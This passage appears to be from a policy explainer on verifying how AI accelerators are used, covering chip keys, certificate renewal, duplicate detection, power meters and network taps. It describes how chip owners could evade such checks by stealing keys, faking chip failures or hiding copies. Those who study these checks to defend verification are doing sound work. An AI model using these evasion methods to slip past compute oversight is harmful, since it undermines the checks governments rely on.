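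Seals on the coolers would make each check quicker. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. They also suggest continuous video monitoring, for which data centres typically already have cameras.

Owners can blame missing chips on ordinary breakdowns. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. Many such faults do not permanently disable a chip, but they are common enough to make a false report of failure believable. A scheme should therefore require owners to hand over failed chips and count any they cannot produce as altered. Inspectors could then look for damage that a normal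 failure would not cause, such as missing wiring above the fuse array.

### Limiting what one key can do

Giving every chip its own key, as NVIDIA does with the H100, makes it much more expensive to impersonate many chips. At the 40 nm rates, impersonating 10,000 chips would cost about $26,000 if they shared a key and about $47 million if each had its own. Separate keys are harder to administer, but manufacturers already have systems for issuing the certificates.

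A designer can also derive the identity key from both a fused secret and a PUF response, so that reading the fuses with an ion beam is not enough to recover the key. This is most useful for protecting model weights and encrypted links, since a thief who wants those may be willing to destroy one chip. It does less to prevent hidden computation, because an owner who wants that already needs an attack that leaves the chip working, and such an attack could read the derived key unless an enclosure PUF blocked it.

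### Renewing keys and detecting copies

Short-lived certificates limit how long a stolen attestation key remains useful. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring guarantee processors to install a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and to block the AI chip from running if they miss one. A scheme could renew certificates with each update. If thefts occurred at random times during a certificate's 90-day life, a stolen key would remain valid for 45 days on average.

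This does not help if the thief has the permanent identity key, because the thief can request new certificates as easily as the chip can. The verifier then has to revoke the identity itself and distrust all the chip's reports since the last inspection that found it intact. A thief can put a false date on a report, so the verifier needs its own record of when each report arrived.

Wrongly revoking an accelerator could cost its owner $55,000, so the two sides need an agreed procedure for examining a suspect chip. Revocation is also impractical if someone finds a cheap attack on a whole model of accelerator, because revoking every chip of that model might leave the verifier with almost no signed reports.

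The verifier may discover a theft when one identity appears in two places. If servers in different countries receive prompt replies signed with the same key at the same moment, someone has copied the key. A registry of declared chips makes this comparison possible. Ansari considers such registries achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced chips in 2023. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the production of flexHEG devices publish its own table of their public keys. Comparing the tables would expose identities that a manufacturer had secretly added.

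Duplicate detection works well against an outside thief, whose reports conflict with the real chip's. An owner who cheats can avoid the conflict by letting the copy report and keeping the real chip offline. To prevent this, the scheme could require each chip to generate a new random key every period and to run only with a licence that names that key. The verifier would license one key per identity and accept only reports signed with that key. To keep the real chip running, the owner would have to license its new key, so the copy could keep reporting only if the owner extracted the new key from the chip every period.

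This defence has two weak points. The chip has to keep the new key somewhere that the old secret does not unlock. If it stores the key in external memory and encrypts it with the fused secret, anyone who has stolen that secret can decrypt the key. The owner may also find a way to disable the licence check.

The verifier could detect dead chips by asking for an answer that only a working accelerator can compute in time, such as a hash of data that fills its memory. A small computer with a stolen key would fail. The verifier should challenge the whole fleet at once, so that an owner who declared 10,000 chips and has 100 dead ones can answer with only 9,900 of them, although the owner could still use undeclared accelerators to answer for the rest.

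### Evidence from outside the chip

A stolen key cannot change the reading on a power meter. At 1,200 watts each, 100 B200 GPUs that falsely report being idle could draw about 120 kilowatts. That is 1 per cent of the 12 megawatts that 10,000 such chips could draw, so a meter for the whole site might miss it. A meter on each rack would show it much more clearly.

Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate simulation, and that no study has measured how often monitoring it would raise a false alarm. Software that combines power readings with data on network and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the tests did not include attempts to deceive it.

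Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification and argue that each, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. One uses security features in the AI chips. Two use external devices, either taps that intercept data passing between chips or sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

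Stolen chip keys would undermine the first layer but leave the others mostly intact. If two of the others each had a 60 per cent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 84 per cent chance. That figure is correct only if their failures are independent, and an owner who controls the building might interfere with both the taps and the meters.

Few of these layers are ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the technical ones until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres. Such inspections would reveal more than an on-chip location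 check, which may disclose only a chip's general area.

### Verification without mutually trusted chips

Some researchers think rival states should not rely on a chip that both have to trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues take this approach in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The case for it is strongest when the states suspect each other of planting weaknesses in hardware. Petrie and Aarne themselves warn that a state involved in designing flexHEGs might make the enclosure vulnerable to a particular laser attack, and that this would be very hard to rule out.

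A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

1. Taps on the network cables hash all traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. They send only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner stores the traffic.
2. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility on the site.
3. Each side uses its own computers there to repeat the computation and check that the results match. Only an agreed finding, such as pass or fail, leaves the facility.

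Each side has to trust only its own computers. The parts that both rely on, such as optical splitters and one-way links, are simple enough for both to inspect. The accelerators sign nothing, so stealing their keys does not help the owner cheat. The owner may also be able to add the taps to existing data centres, whereas Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development.

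The owner might evade the taps by sending data by radio or over the power lines. Repeating a computation exactly requires detailed records, because small differences in how chips group and order their arithmetic can change the result. The verifier also can't tap a data centre it doesn't know about, so the scheme still depends on tracking chips.

It also doesn't eliminate the problem of protecting a secret in hostile hands. The verifier has to know that the hashes came from its own taps. If the taps sign them, each tap holds a key inside a building that the other side controls. However, taps are simpler than accelerators, and a scheme needs far fewer of them. If each served 300 accelerators, a site with 10,000 would need about 34. That is few enough for the verifier to watch them with cameras and replace some at random to examine in its own laboratory.
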